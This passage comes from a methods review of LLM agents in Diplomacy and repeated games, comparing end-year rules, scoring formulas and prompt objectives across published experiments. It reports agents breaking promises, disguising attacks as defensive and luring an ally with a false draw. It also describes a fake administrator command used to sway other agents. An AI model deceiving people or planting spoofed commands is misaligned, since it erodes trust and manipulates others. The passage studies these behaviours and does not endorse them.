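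These figures are less precise than they look, because Affonso ran only one trial for each combination of frontier model, game and opponent. The frontier models also played against fixed programs, some of which always defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent defected, so its decline may be at least partly a response to those programs rather than to the approaching end. Gemini's sudden drop is harder to explain that way. Results for one model may also not apply to its successor. Overall cooperation fell from 50.3 percent to 1.5 percent between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano but rose from 8.3 percent to 56.8 percent between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash.

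Cooperation also falls in games with more than two players. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large in a public goods game, where each player chooses whether to pay into a common pool that grows and is then split equally among all players. Three copies of the same model played ten rounds and were told the length in advance. Cooperation usually began at around 40 to 60 percent, fell from early in the game and collapsed in the final rounds. The study had no comparison group with an unknown ending, so it is unclear how much of the decline the announcement caused.

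*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found a more gradual change in a market game where companies choose how much to produce. The agents, based on Gemini Pro, counted the remaining rounds when explaining their choices. Yao and colleagues fitted this behavior with a model in which the weight an agent gives to the other companies' profits shrinks in proportion to the rounds left and reaches zero in the last one. If Diplomacy agents behaved similarly, an announced end year would weaken alliances well before the final turn.

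Teo's experiments give the clearest contrary result. In a four-player, ten-round public goods game, each player could contribute up to 20 tokens per round. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had a stated chance of continuing than when it had a fixed length. But its contributions didn't drop in the last round. Even when the prompt identified the final round, the model contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature setting. Human contributions to the same game fell by 0.91 tokens per round. Smaller versions of Qwen didn't respond to the type of ending. Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in more capable models, which would fit Affonso's results for Gemini.

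Messages may change these results too. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, studied four small models in ten-round games without telling them the length. When the players could exchange a one-sentence message before each move, the share of rounds in which they changed their action fell from 63.8 to 18.9 percent. The study didn't test a known ending, but an effect this large is a reason not to assume that results from games without messages apply to full-press Diplomacy.

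No published Diplomacy experiment appears to vary only the announced end year. An experimenter could run the same models in the same seats, under the same scoring rule and stated objective, and stop every game after 1910. The experimenter would tell the agents this in half the games and give no end year in the other half, then compare attacks on allies, units left to guard borders and center changes year by year. Stopping every game at the same point matters because comparing an announced 1910 end with an announced 1920 end would mix the effect of knowing the end with the effect of having more time. Any extra attacks in the games with an announced end should come mainly in the last year or two, unless the agents reason backward from the end over many more years.

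### Choosing an arrangement

A fixed, announced end year is the easiest to run. It gives all agents the same information, keeps the cost predictable and resembles most human tournaments. However, play in the last years may be poor evidence of how the agents would behave in a game that continued. An experimenter interested in trust can count betrayals in the last two years separately, or exclude them, and still score the final board. Draw-size scoring removes most of the reward for grabbing centers on the last turn, but it is likely to lead to more attempts to eliminate small powers.

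A fixed end year costs the same to run whether or not the agents know it. If they don't, they will still guess when play will stop, perhaps from what they have read about tournaments or published experiments, such as the test harness that ends in 1925. Two agents with different guesses may play the same position very differently. When Yao and colleagues left out the number of rounds, their agents seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, and how much they did so depended on the model. A hidden end also penalizes an agent that gives up a center in 1910 to prepare a stronger attack for 1911 if the game ends before the attack.

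Hiding the end also changes what counts as a mistake. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could exchange messages played 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and saw only the number of the current round. They cooperated 89 to 95 percent of the time through to the end. The first version of the paper compared this with the backward-induction prediction of constant defection, but the second version corrects that because the prediction applies only if the players know when the game will end. Similarly, an agent that stays loyal in the last year of a Diplomacy game hasn't necessarily missed an opportunity if nobody told it the game was about to end.

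With a random ending, an experimenter can tell agents truthfully how the game will end without giving them a known last turn, but the games vary widely in length. Suppose every game runs through 1907 and has a 90 percent chance of continuing after that year and each later one. If nobody won first, the average game would end in 1916, one in ten would stop in 1907, and about one in seven would still be running after 1925. An experimenter could draw a set of end years in advance and use the same set for every model, so that no model gets longer games by luck. Payne and Alloui-Cros limited their games to 30 rounds to avoid very long ones. If agents know about such a limit, any game that gets near it again has a known last turn.

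Playing every game to a finish allows for slow solo wins, but it costs the most to run and still needs a rule for ending deadlocks. On webDiplomacy, the agent in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* proposed a draw if it had gained no centers for two years, or if it expected a lower score from playing on than from an immediate draw. An experimenter could instead end any game in which no center has changed hands for several years. Agents who know this rule may trade a center back and forth to prolong the game, so the rule also needs a limit on the game's total length.

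Townsend also describes letting tournament officials decide who belongs in the draw when time runs out, for example by checking whether an alliance has more than 20 centers or can prove that nobody could stop it. This preserves some results that the time limit would otherwise prevent. But the officials have to assume that the alliance would stay together, and Townsend warns that a lot can happen on the way to a win. That assumption is a problem in an experiment about betrayal, where the experimenter wants to measure whether alliances hold.

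Playing longer games also means an experimenter can run fewer of them on the same budget. Playing 20 games through 1925 takes 500 game years, enough for 50 games through 1910. If scores vary equally in both versions and each year costs about the same, the margin of error on a model's average score would be nearly 40 percent smaller in the shorter games. The shorter games are therefore a good choice for studying how models handle the opening and the first alliances, but a poor one for studying whether they can win, because playing more games that stop in 1910 won't show which models would have soloed by 1918.

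An experimenter who saves the board after every autumn can re-score long games as if they had ended in an earlier year. This shows only what the earlier end would have cut off, because agents who had known about it might have played differently.

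## What language models are told to want and what they are scored on

A person entering a Diplomacy tournament can read the scoring rule and ask the director about it, but a language model knows the rule only if the experimenter puts it in the prompt. Otherwise the model must rely on the objective in its instructions and whatever it learned about Diplomacy in training. Duffy and colleagues told their agents that only a solo victory counted, then ranked the models with a score made up mostly of years survived and centers held.

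### A solo in the prompt, survival and centers in the score

Their harness, the software that connects a language model to the game, turns the board into text that lists units, centers, nearby enemies and possible orders. Each model also keeps a private diary, a list of goals and a rating of every other power from enemy to ally. Before each movement turn, the models exchange messages in three rounds. If a model fails to produce a valid order for a unit after a retry, that unit stays where it is.

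Each model played 20 games as France, all stopped at 1925, against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, which played the other powers. Facing the same opponents makes the models' scores easier to compare, though the ranking might differ against stronger players.

The system prompt sets the goal of world domination through 18 supply centers and adds tips such as "Expand aggressively". The prompt for writing orders is stricter: "Control 18 supply centers. Nothing else will do." The agents also see the end year every turn, so they can identify the last turn. The prompts printed in the appendix to the August 2025 preprint omit the score, the value of a draw and any reason to prefer survival to elimination. Duffy and colleagues kept the design and the formula in the conference version, published in March 2026, but dropped the appendix, so anyone who reads only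 that version will miss the mismatch between the prompts and the scoring.

The score is the number of years France survived, counted from 1900, plus the number of centers it held at the end. If France wins, it gets credit for all 25 years, plus one point for each year between the win and 1925. A solo win in 1915 with 18 centers therefore earns 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

| Result for France | Score | Objective in the prompt |
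|---|---|---|
| Solo in 1915 with 18 centers | 53 | Achieved |
| Solo in 1925 with 18 centers | 43 | Achieved |
| Survives to 1925 with 17 centers | 42 | Failed |
| Survives to 1925 with 3 centers | 28 | Failed |
| Eliminated in 1905 | 5 | Failed |

In the final year, the eighteenth center adds one point, like any other center, but under the objective stated in the prompt it determines whether a power succeeds or fails. If France drops from 17 centers to 3, it loses 14 points, though both results count equally as failure under that objective.

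The formula also does not penalize losing to another power's solo. In effect, it is center-count scoring in which losers keep their points, with extra points for survival and an early win.

The mismatch affects when betrayal is worthwhile. On the same 13-13-8 board, suppose France is the attacker and drops to 9 centers if it fails. If all the powers survive to 1925, loyalty earns France 38 points and a failed attack earns 34. A solo in 1925 earns 43, so the attack breaks even at a 4/9, or 44 percent, chance of success. For a solo in 1915, the break-even chance is 4/19, or 21 percent. An agent that takes "Nothing else will do" literally should attack if it has any chance of a solo. With a 5 percent chance of a solo in 1925, obeying the prompt would lower its average score by about 3.5 points.

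A model that follows its instructions can therefore rank below one that doesn't. Suppose a bold model wins three games in ten, each in 1920, and survives with 6 centers in the other seven. It averages 36.1 points, while a cautious model that never wins but always finishes with 13 centers averages 38.

Scoring survival and supply centers helps distinguish between weak models that never win a solo. But the experimenter could have told the agents that both counted toward their score.

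### What the results show about incentives

OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 39.5. Mistral-Small scored 31.1 and gemma-3-12b came last with 29.4. The margins of error for the top two were more than three points either way, so the order at the top is uncertain. The scores correlate at 0.65 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, which suggests the score partly reflects general ability. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of incentives, because every model had the same instructions and scoring rule.

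The averages also don't show how often a model achieved its stated objective of winning. A model could score 41.2 by surviving every game with about 16 centers and never winning, or by winning in 1915 in 46 percent of its games and surviving the others with 6 centers.

Duffy and colleagues noticed that other powers stayed friendly toward o3 even as it grew, and wondered whether good relations made it less likely to take allies' territory. They reran o3 and Kimi-K2 without messages, and the gap between them widened from 0.65 points (p = 0.79) to 3.1 (p = 0.021). This fits the idea but is weak evidence for it, because a rough calculation from the p-values gives the change in the gap a standard error of about 2.8 points, which is larger than the change itself.

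They also measured how often four of the models broke promises, using eight games for each. GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, then judged from the next set of orders whether France had kept them. The overall share of promises broken ranged from 35.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2 percent for Kimi-K2. The share varied much more by type of promise.

| Model | Defense | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
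|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that models are beginning to understand the strategic downside of promises, because they break the ones that would most limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to carry out. A model keeps a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9 percent of the time under the original prompts. To keep a promise of support, a model has to write a correct support order, and models often got these wrong. Under the judge's instructions, a failure to give promised support counted as a broken promise, whatever the reason.

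The defense and neutrality columns are therefore better evidence of betrayal. Kimi-K2 broke promises of neutrality almost three times as often as Gemini. It also promised more joint attacks, but that explains little of the overall gap, because with Gemini's mix of promises Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48 percent of its promises.

The judging also needs more validation. On a sample of 50 messages, three GPT-4o judges with different randomness settings reached moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). This test compared GPT-4o with itself, so it doesn't show whether a person would agree. The harness already prompts each model to record privately which agreements it intends to keep. Comparing that record with its orders would help separate planned betrayals from mistakes.

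None of these rates shows whether the scoring rule or the stated objective caused the betrayals, because neither varied. The prompt experiments come closer to testing this. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions in three steps so that models would hold less often. In the last version, they told the agents that holding meant a zero percent win rate and that their units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". Mistral-Small's holds fell from 58.9 to 24.1 percent of orders. Devstral-Small's wins as France rose from 3 in 10 games to 9 in 10. If the prompts made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise about 2 percent of the time.

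The scoring rule and the goal of 18 centers stayed the same throughout, so the extra wins came from other changes in the wording. The new prompts contained tactical advice, examples of support orders and more aggressive language, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered most. It does show that an experimenter who changes the scoring rule must keep the tactical advice fixed, because a change in the advice could easily hide the rule's effect or be mistaken for it.

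The same advice may help some models more than others. In Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* (2025), Duffy reports that aggressive prompting turned GPT-5 from a "patsy" into a formidable contender, while Claude Sonnet 4 played well without it. A ranking based on a single prompt therefore partly reflects how well that prompt suits each model.

Sometimes a model's play fits neither the stated objective nor the score. In one game that Duffy and colleagues describe, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. In 1903 o3 demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 agreed, although it had a defensible position, and o3 then moved on Ankara as well. By the autumn of 1905 Turkey had lost its last center, and Kimi-K2 was passing o3 information about Italy. Giving up Constantinople took Turkey further from the 18 centers needed to win, and elimination in 1905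 would be worth only 5 points. This is a single game, chosen as an illustration, but it is a reason not to infer what a model thinks the rule is from its moves.

### Changing the objective in Welfare Diplomacy

*Welfare Diplomacy*, an earlier experiment, changed the game's objective. It removes the solo victory and ends the game after a fixed number of years. Each winter, after builds and removals, every player gets one point for each center that isn't supporting a unit, so a power with 5 centers and 2 units gets 3 points. Players aim to collect as many points as possible, and there is no winner.

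This reverses the incentive to grab centers at the end. Suppose a power with no units builds one in the winter of 1905, captures an undefended center in 1906 and then disbands the unit. It gives up one point in 1905 and gains one in each winter from 1906 to 1910, for a net gain of four if the game stops in 1910. If it builds the unit in 1909 instead, its net gain is zero.

The researchers ran five ten-year games for each condition, with seven copies of the same model in each. They used models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. Agents captured far fewer centers from each other than in the standard game. GPT-4 took the unowned centers, disbanded its units and, in the games the researchers read, never rebuilt them. In the standard game, it planned attacks and described them to other players as defensive, though it still fought much less than people usually do.

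The difference is large, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the scoring rule because the variant also changes what a player gives up for a unit, how the game ends and the text of the prompt. The agents may simply have responded to words like "welfare" in the prompt.

A further test suggests that the GPT-4 agents hadn't worked out the incentives. The researchers added a player that behaved like them until the others had disarmed or three years had passed. It then attacked using a program trained on no-press Diplomacy, and disarmed again near the end to collect points. One such player was enough to exploit the rest. The GPT-4 agents kept trusting openly aggressive neighbors and disbanding units beside them. Players who understood the incentives would have seen that undefended centers invite attack and kept some means of punishing it.

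### The promise of a four-way draw

If the prompt doesn't give the value of a draw, an agent has to guess it. Before the benchmark, Duffy built a live-streamed version of Diplomacy for Every, a technology publication. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025), a news report based on Duffy's account, describes one game in which OpenAI's model persuaded Claude to abandon its ally, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and aim for a four-way draw. OpenAI's model then eliminated Claude and won.

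Firstpost calls the winner "ChatGPT 3.0", but the model was o3. Every's *Would your LLM ever lie to you* probably describes the same game. Gemini, playing Germany, looked likely to win, and o3 led a coalition to stop it while secretly protecting Germany from elimination. At the last moment, o3 took the victory for itself.

The rules that Every's *AI Diplomacy* sets out for readers make the first power to own 18 centers the winner and don't mention a draw. If the models played by those rules, o3 was offering Claude a draw that wasn't possible.

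How bad Claude's decision was depends on what a draw was worth. Suppose Gemini was certain to win unless Claude changed sides. Under draw-size scoring, a four-way draw would be worth 25 points and a loss would be worth zero, so any chance that o3 would keep its word justified switching. Under solo-only scoring, Claude would gain nothing from a draw, so switching made sense only if it improved Claude's own chance of winning. If the game could not end in a draw, Claude had misunderstood the game.

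Every says that Claude models showed a persistent preference for peace, even when it meant certain defeat. That preference may explain the choice, but so might a belief, learned from human games, that draws count. An experimenter could test the second explanation by repeating the offer from the same position under two prompts, one giving a draw 25 points and the other stating that only a solo scores. If Claude accepted equally often under both, the belief would be a less likely explanation.

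### The same incentives in different numbers

An experimenter who writes the rule into the prompt also has to pick a scale. A four-way draw can be worth 0.25, 25 or 250 points, as long as a solo is worth 1, 100 or 1,000 respectively. The break-even probability for betrayal is the same in each case, because a constant that multiplies every score cancels out of the formula.

Language models may still respond differently. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. The players received penalties of 0, 2, 6 or 10 depending on their choices. The researchers multiplied all four penalties by a constant, using ten values from 0.01 to 1,000. They also told each player it was either cooperative or selfish.

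The table shows the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. The last two columns show how many percentage points more often a model cooperated when told it was cooperative rather than selfish.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | "Cooperative" effect, no penalty above 1 | "Cooperative" effect, larger scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22 | +21 |
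| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44 | −30 |

Grok went from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating, although the incentives hadn't changed. Every model's behavior changed more than chance would explain, but not all in the same direction, so the average across models changed less than most individual models did. Instructions about character could also have the opposite of the expected effect: with the smallest penalties, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish, and Qwen3 and Grok did so with larger penalties too.

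The largest changes came at or below the original scale, where many of the penalties were fractions. The study can't separate the effect of the numbers' size from the effect of how they are written, and a two-player game without messages differs greatly from full-press Diplomacy. Still, the result is a reason to score agents from 0 to 100 instead of using the hobby's convention of dividing one point, and to repeat some games on another scale before attributing a change in behavior to the scoring rule.

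### Writing the rule into the prompt

The simplest way to avoid the mismatch in Duffy and colleagues' experiment is to make the scoring rule the stated objective. The prompt has to cover every possible ending, including another player's solo and a game that stops at the end year. For sum-of-squares scoring, it could read:

> If a player owns 18 or more supply centers after an autumn turn, that player scores 100 and everyone else scores 0. If the game ends any other way, your score is 100 times the square of your number of centers, divided by the sum of the squares of all players' numbers of centers. For example, players with 12, 9, 8 and 5 centers score 45.9, 25.8, 20.4 and 8.0. Play for the highest average score over many games. The other six players have the same instructions.

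The sentence about average scores specifies how the agent should treat risk. Without it, an agent could reasonably accept a lower average for a safer result, or gamble to finish first. The last sentence matters because an agent that knows only its own rule has to guess what its allies want.

The prompts should leave out advice such as "Expand aggressively", because it favors one style of play whatever the scoring rule. If models need tactical help to play at all, every condition should include the same help. In Duffy and colleagues' harness, the model writes messages, summaries and orders in response to separate prompts, so the scoring rule needs to appear in all of them. The model also updates its list of goals after each round of negotiation. If "win with 18 centers" gets onto that list early, it could conflict with the scoring rule for the rest of the game.

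*Welfare Diplomacy* tested the effect of removing parts of its prompt one at a time. Some removals improved the results of a small Claude model, perhaps because a shorter prompt confused it less. Reused prompts can also contain old errors. Han and colleagues took Arabic and Chinese prompts from an earlier project in which the outcomes were penalties but the goal was to maximize a reward. They kept the wording and reported the problem. In a new experiment, somebody should read each finished prompt as the agent will receive it.

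Duffy (2025) recalls in *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* that the first prompts overloaded the models with tables, and the models responded with random and often illegal moves. Duffy's collaborator Sam Paech asked, "Could you play the game given this context?" The answer was no, and the team rewrote the prompts in plain text. The same test can be applied to scoring by asking whether a person could work out the value of a 17-center finish from the prompt. With the prompts in the preprint's appendix, a person would conclude that it was worth nothing.

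### Checking that the model has understood the rule

Legal moves are not evidence that a model understands the objective. *Welfare Diplomacy* reports a proficiency score based on readable output, valid orders and the share of centers that somebody owns. An agent could do well on all three while pursuing the wrong goal.

A short quiz is a better start. The experimenter gives the model the rule and asks for each player's score on boards that aren't in the prompt, such as a draw at 17-11-6 or a solo at 18-10-6. The quiz should be in a separate conversation from the game, because working through the scores might change how the model plays.

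A model may calculate the scores correctly and still ignore them when choosing a move. The next test therefore uses decisions where the best answer depends on the scoring rule. Three such decisions are enough to distinguish the rules below. Each number is the amount by which the proposed action would change the player's score.

| Decision | Draw-size | Sum-of-squares | Center-count, losers keep points |
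|---|---|---|---|
| England has 12 centers. Should it let Russia (9) and Turkey (8) eliminate Italy (5) and take 2 and 3 of its centers? | Yes, +8.3 | No, −8.6 | No difference |
| Germany has 16 centers, Italy 14 and France 4. Should Italy split France's centers with Germany and let Germany win 18-16? | No, −33.3 | No, −41.9 | Yes, +5.9 |
| It is the last autumn at 13-13-8. Should a leader take one center from its equal ally, at no risk? | No difference | Yes, +6.5 | Yes, +2.9 |

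The alternative in each case is a draw on the existing board. The prompt has to make that clear, because a model might otherwise refuse the second offer and play on for a win. If a model gives the same three answers under every rule, it is probably relying on a general idea of good play.

The final check is whether the rule affects orders in a real position. Duffy and colleagues developed a method for this called Critical State Analysis. They save a position and replay a single phase 30 to 120 times, changing one part of the prompt. This takes about an eightieth of the computation needed to play the same number of full games, and 120 replays cost less than $10. For a choice a model makes half the time, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points with 30 replays and 9 with 120.

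The researchers used the method to test persuasion. They started from a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and told Turkey to win them over with a particular tactic. Lying changed a power's private rating of Turkey 11 percent of the time, and a fake administrator command did so 31 percent of the time. A power can change its rating and still attack, so a test of the scoring rule should count orders instead, such as how often England moves to protect Italy under sum-of-squares scoring compared with draw-size scoring.

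The replays should include a third condition that states the same rule on a different scale. Since the incentives are identical, any difference between the two scales comes from the presentation of the numbers or from chance. If multiplying every score by ten changes England's orders as much as switching from draw-size to sum-of-squares scoring does, the experimenter can't yet attribute the effect of the switch to the incentives.

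## The scoring rules behind published Diplomacy agents

Experimenters can run these checks on their own agents, but readers of a published result have to work out from the paper what the score measures. They can't learn much from the number alone, because it also depends on the opponents. *DipLLM* reports four average scores for one agent under one formula: 61 percent in games with general-purpose language models, 29 percent against six copies of an older program called DipNet, 23 percent in a group of specialist programs, and 17 percent against Cicero, an agent that Meta published in 2022.

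To interpret a score, a reader needs to know what the agent learned to maximize, which scoring rule the testers applied, when the games stopped, which power the agent played and who its opponents were. The training reward is the number an agent learns to maximize. An off-the-shelf language model has no such reward for Diplomacy, so the objective stated in its prompt serves instead.

The score of an average player also depends on the measure. If the seven shares always add up to 100 percent, seven equally good players get 14.3 percent each. Their win rates are lower if some games are drawn, because nobody wins a draw. *DipLLM* marks a win rate of 14.3 percent as equal performance, which is right only if every game ends in a solo. If 45 percent of games do, equally good players win about 6.5 percent each. Against Cicero, DipLLM won 13.1 percent of its games, which looks slightly worse than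 average when compared with 14.3 percent, but its score of 16.7 percent was better than average.

### DipNet's reward

In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained DipNet on more than 150,000 human games. One version only imitated human moves, so it had no reward. A second version started from the first and improved by playing against itself. Its reward was the average of two numbers. The first was a running count that rose by 1 for each supply center gained and fell by 1 for each one lost. The second, given at the end of the game, was 34 points for a solo or, in a draw, a share of 34 points in proportion to centers.

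The final reward is center-count scoring in which a solo takes everything. The running count makes winning less important. In a draw, one more center usually adds 1 point to the average, half from the capture and half from the final share. The eighteenth center adds 9 points, because the final reward jumps from 17 to 34. It is therefore worth nine ordinary centers, compared with 17 under the final reward alone. The running count also softens a defeat. A player who starts with three centers and has ten when somebody else wins still gets 3.5 points. (These figures ignore any discount on later rewards.)

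Paquette and colleagues tested the program by reporting how often it won, led a draw, survived or lost all its centers, rather than by using this reward. They also calculated a TrueSkill rating, which estimates skill from the order in which players finish. They ranked eliminated players by how long they lasted and survivors by how many centers they held. A player who wins with 18 centers and a player who leads a draw with nine therefore both finish first, although the training reward treats them very differently.

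The two tests gave different results for the self-play version. Its TrueSkill rating was 27.4, about the same as the imitator's 28.1. But one copy of the self-play version won 14.0 percent of 1,000 games against six imitators, while one imitator won only 6.2 percent against six copies of the self-play version. This may be partly because TrueSkill gives no extra credit for solos. The opponents also differed, since the TrueSkill games mixed several programs.

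Later papers can misstate the scoring rules that earlier agents used. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) scores draws by sum-of-squares and cites Paquette and colleagues as doing the same. But Paquette and colleagues never use sum-of-squares in their paper. They name draw-size and center-count scoring as the usual systems and train their agent on the reward described above.

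### Diplodocus and the move to sum-of-squares

Diplodocus, the no-press agent of Bakhtin and colleagues, learned from sum-of-squares scores, with the whole score going to the winner of a solo. Its planning method also subtracted a penalty for departing from a model of human play. The researchers trained two versions, generally with heavier penalties for Diplodocus-High than for Diplodocus-Low. When choosing its own moves, each version used a very small penalty, so it mostly pursued the score.

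Training and testing games ended at random under the same rule. Each game had a 20 percent chance of stopping at the start of each year from 1909 to 1912, and a 40 percent chance each year from 1913. The human players knew these probabilities but not the actual end year. If nobody won first, the average game would stop after about 1911, and fewer than one in a hundred would reach the end of 1920. Duffy and colleagues stopped their language-model games at 1925, so Diplodocus scores come from much shorter games.

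The main test was a 200-game tournament in which one agent played against six people in each game. Four agents played 50 games each. Diplodocus-High had an average score of 27 percent, Diplodocus-Low 26 percent and BRBot 23 percent, each with a standard error of 4 points. BRBot had learned the best response to a model of human play. DORA, which had learned entirely by playing itself, averaged 13 percent with a standard error of 3 points. The tournament gives good evidence that Diplodocus-High was better than DORA with human opponents, but it doesn't show whether Diplodocus-High was better than BRBot.

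In a second test, against a fixed group of other programs, Diplodocus-High scored 28 percent and BRBot scored 18 percent, with errors of about 1 percentage point. BRBot may be better suited to playing people than programs, so this result doesn't settle which agent is better against people.

Bakhtin and colleagues report one exception to sum-of-squares scoring, for anonymous games against people in which a human host chose the rule. The tournament players were also anonymous, and it is not entirely clear from the paper whether the exception applies to any tournament games. The tournament's average scores are easiest to read as sum-of-squares shares, but an analyst with the game files should check this.

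The researchers also used the tournament to estimate how much the choice of power matters. They fitted Elo ratings, a common measure of playing strength, with a separate adjustment for each power. The adjustment was plus 59 points for France and minus 43 for England. Among seven equally rated players, France would therefore get about 20 percent of the total score and England 11 percent. A score of 20 percent is average for an agent that always plays France, but good for one that plays all seven powers equally often. These estimates come from short games without messages and may not hold for language models in full-press games.

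### Richelieu and Cicero

Cicero plays the full-press game, using a language model to negotiate and a separate model, trained by reinforcement learning, to plan. *DipLLM* cites it as an earlier agent that used sum-of-squares scoring. Researchers have since used Cicero as an opponent for newer agents, but its results vary greatly between tests.

*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent built around an existing language model. The agent writes down intermediate goals, judges whether other players are lying, and keeps a memory of what happened. It plays against itself to add to this memory, grading each earlier goal by how well it served the long-term aim of winning. It has no numerical reward like DipNet's, and the C-Diplo score that the researchers use for testing doesn't appear to guide what it learns.

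Their version of C-Diplo differs slightly from the one Harris describes. A solo is worth 93 points instead of 100, each loser gets 1 point instead of nothing, and the bonus for leading a draw is 37 instead of 38. With these changes, the seven scores add up to 99 whether the game ends in a solo or a draw.

In full-press games, Richelieu controlled four randomly chosen powers and Cicero the other three, or the other way around, and each copy played for itself. Richelieu's win rate per power was 6.8 percent when it controlled four powers and 6.7 percent when it controlled three, compared with 6.0 and 6.1 percent for Cicero. Guan and colleagues also report that Richelieu's C-Diplo score was about 10 percent higher, a lead of about 1.4 points given the average score of 14.1.

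The difference in wins is weak evidence that Richelieu is stronger. Guan and colleagues say they typically play 1,000 games, so the margin of error on the difference in win rates would be about 1.2 points, which is larger than the difference. Comparisons within their system show bigger effects. A bare language model won 0.4 percent of games against Cicero. Adding all of Richelieu's parts except self-play raised this to 5.2 percent, and adding self-play raised it to 6.7 percent.

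Richelieu's "defeated" rate counts every power that loses to another player's solo, even a runner-up with 16 centers. About 45 percent of the games with four Richelieus ended in a solo, and the average power's defeat rate was also about 45 percent. Other players' solos account for about 39 of those 45 percentage points, and eliminations in drawn games for only about 6. Reading "defeated" as "eliminated" would therefore suggest that powers lost all their centers far more often than the figures show.

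### DipLLM's version of sum-of-squares

DipLLM adapts Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, to the no-press game. DipNet played the training games, a search program estimated the value of different orders, and the language model learned to choose orders with high estimates. These estimates come from an existing value function, but the paper doesn't give the scoring rule behind it. The prompt tells the model to use its units to control supply centers and doesn't assign a value to a solo or a draw.

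In the main comparison, DipLLM scored 23.0 percent and won 22.3 percent of its games, while Cicero scored 20.8 percent and won 20.5 percent. Both agents played without search, the step in which a program compares possible orders before moving. Leaving out search makes the comparison quick and treats the two agents alike, but it also removes part of Cicero's usual planning. In another test, Cicero used search and DipLLM did not, and DipLLM still won more than 14.3 percent of games.

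DipLLM's reported scores can't follow the usual sum-of-squares rule, in which a solo is worth 100 percent. In games with general-purpose language models, DipLLM won 69.7 percent of the time but scored 60.7 percent. If each win were worth 100 percent, its average score would be at least 69.7 percent. The paper's formula makes no exception for solos, so the researchers probably applied it to every final board, which gives most winners well under 100 percent.

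Without the exception, a leader who moves from a 17-11-6 draw to an 18-10-6 solo gains only 5.6 points, compared with 35.2 under the usual rule. DipLLM and Diplodocus scores therefore measure different things, although both papers call the measure sum-of-squares.

The outcome labels also differ. DipLLM counts a player who loses to a solo as a survivor if that player still has a center. Its win, survival and defeat rates add up to 100 percent, so its "most centers" category must overlap with the others. Paquette and colleagues and Guan and colleagues use "most centers" as a separate category for players who lead a draw. In the games with general-purpose models, DipLLM has the most centers 68.2 percent of the time. That is lower than its win rate, so the category can't include every win, and higher than its 27.1 percent survival rate, so it can't consist only of draws. It is safer to ignore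 that column.

### Centers and regions in SPIN-Bench

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested off-the-shelf language models on planning puzzles and games, including Diplomacy. For Diplomacy, it reports how many supply centers and how many regions each model controls at the end. Regions without a center have no value under the rules, so the region count measures how widely a model spread out, not how close it came to winning.

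In a preliminary test of whether a model could conquer territory at all, the model played France against six powers that never moved or built units. OpenAI's o1-preview won in 7 game years and GPT-4o in 16. The researchers stopped the other games after 20 years, when DeepSeek-R1 had only 16 centers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 9. These models are old by 2026 standards, and the test involved no diplomacy.

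In the main games, the model under test controlled one to three powers, and other models played the rest. The table shows how many centers o1 and GPT-4o each held as the model under test, without and with negotiation.

| Models in the game | Powers of the tested model | o1, without and with messages | GPT-4o, without and with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Italy, Russia, Turkey | 27, 15 | 22, 18 |
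| 3 | Russia, Turkey | 20, 10 | 15, 18 |
| 4 | Russia | 17, 10 | 15, 17 |
| 5 | Germany | 15, 4 | 1, 6 |

The rows are not comparable because a model playing Italy, Russia and Turkey starts with ten centers, while one playing Germany starts with three. The 27 centers in the first row are the combined total for three powers, so they don't show whether any one power reached 18.

Yao and colleagues conclude that negotiation can disrupt planning in models such as o1. The drop appears in all four arrangements, but each figure seems to come from a single game. Opponents who can talk may also be better at uniting against a leader. That explanation fits the two-model game less well, because GPT-4o already controlled all four of o1's opponents. Repeating each arrangement with the powers swapped would give a better test.

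### The main agents side by side

In this table, "none given" means the test description gives no year limit. The results are the headline figures under each project's own scoring rule.

| Agent or test | Training reward | Evaluation rule | End condition | Seats and opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
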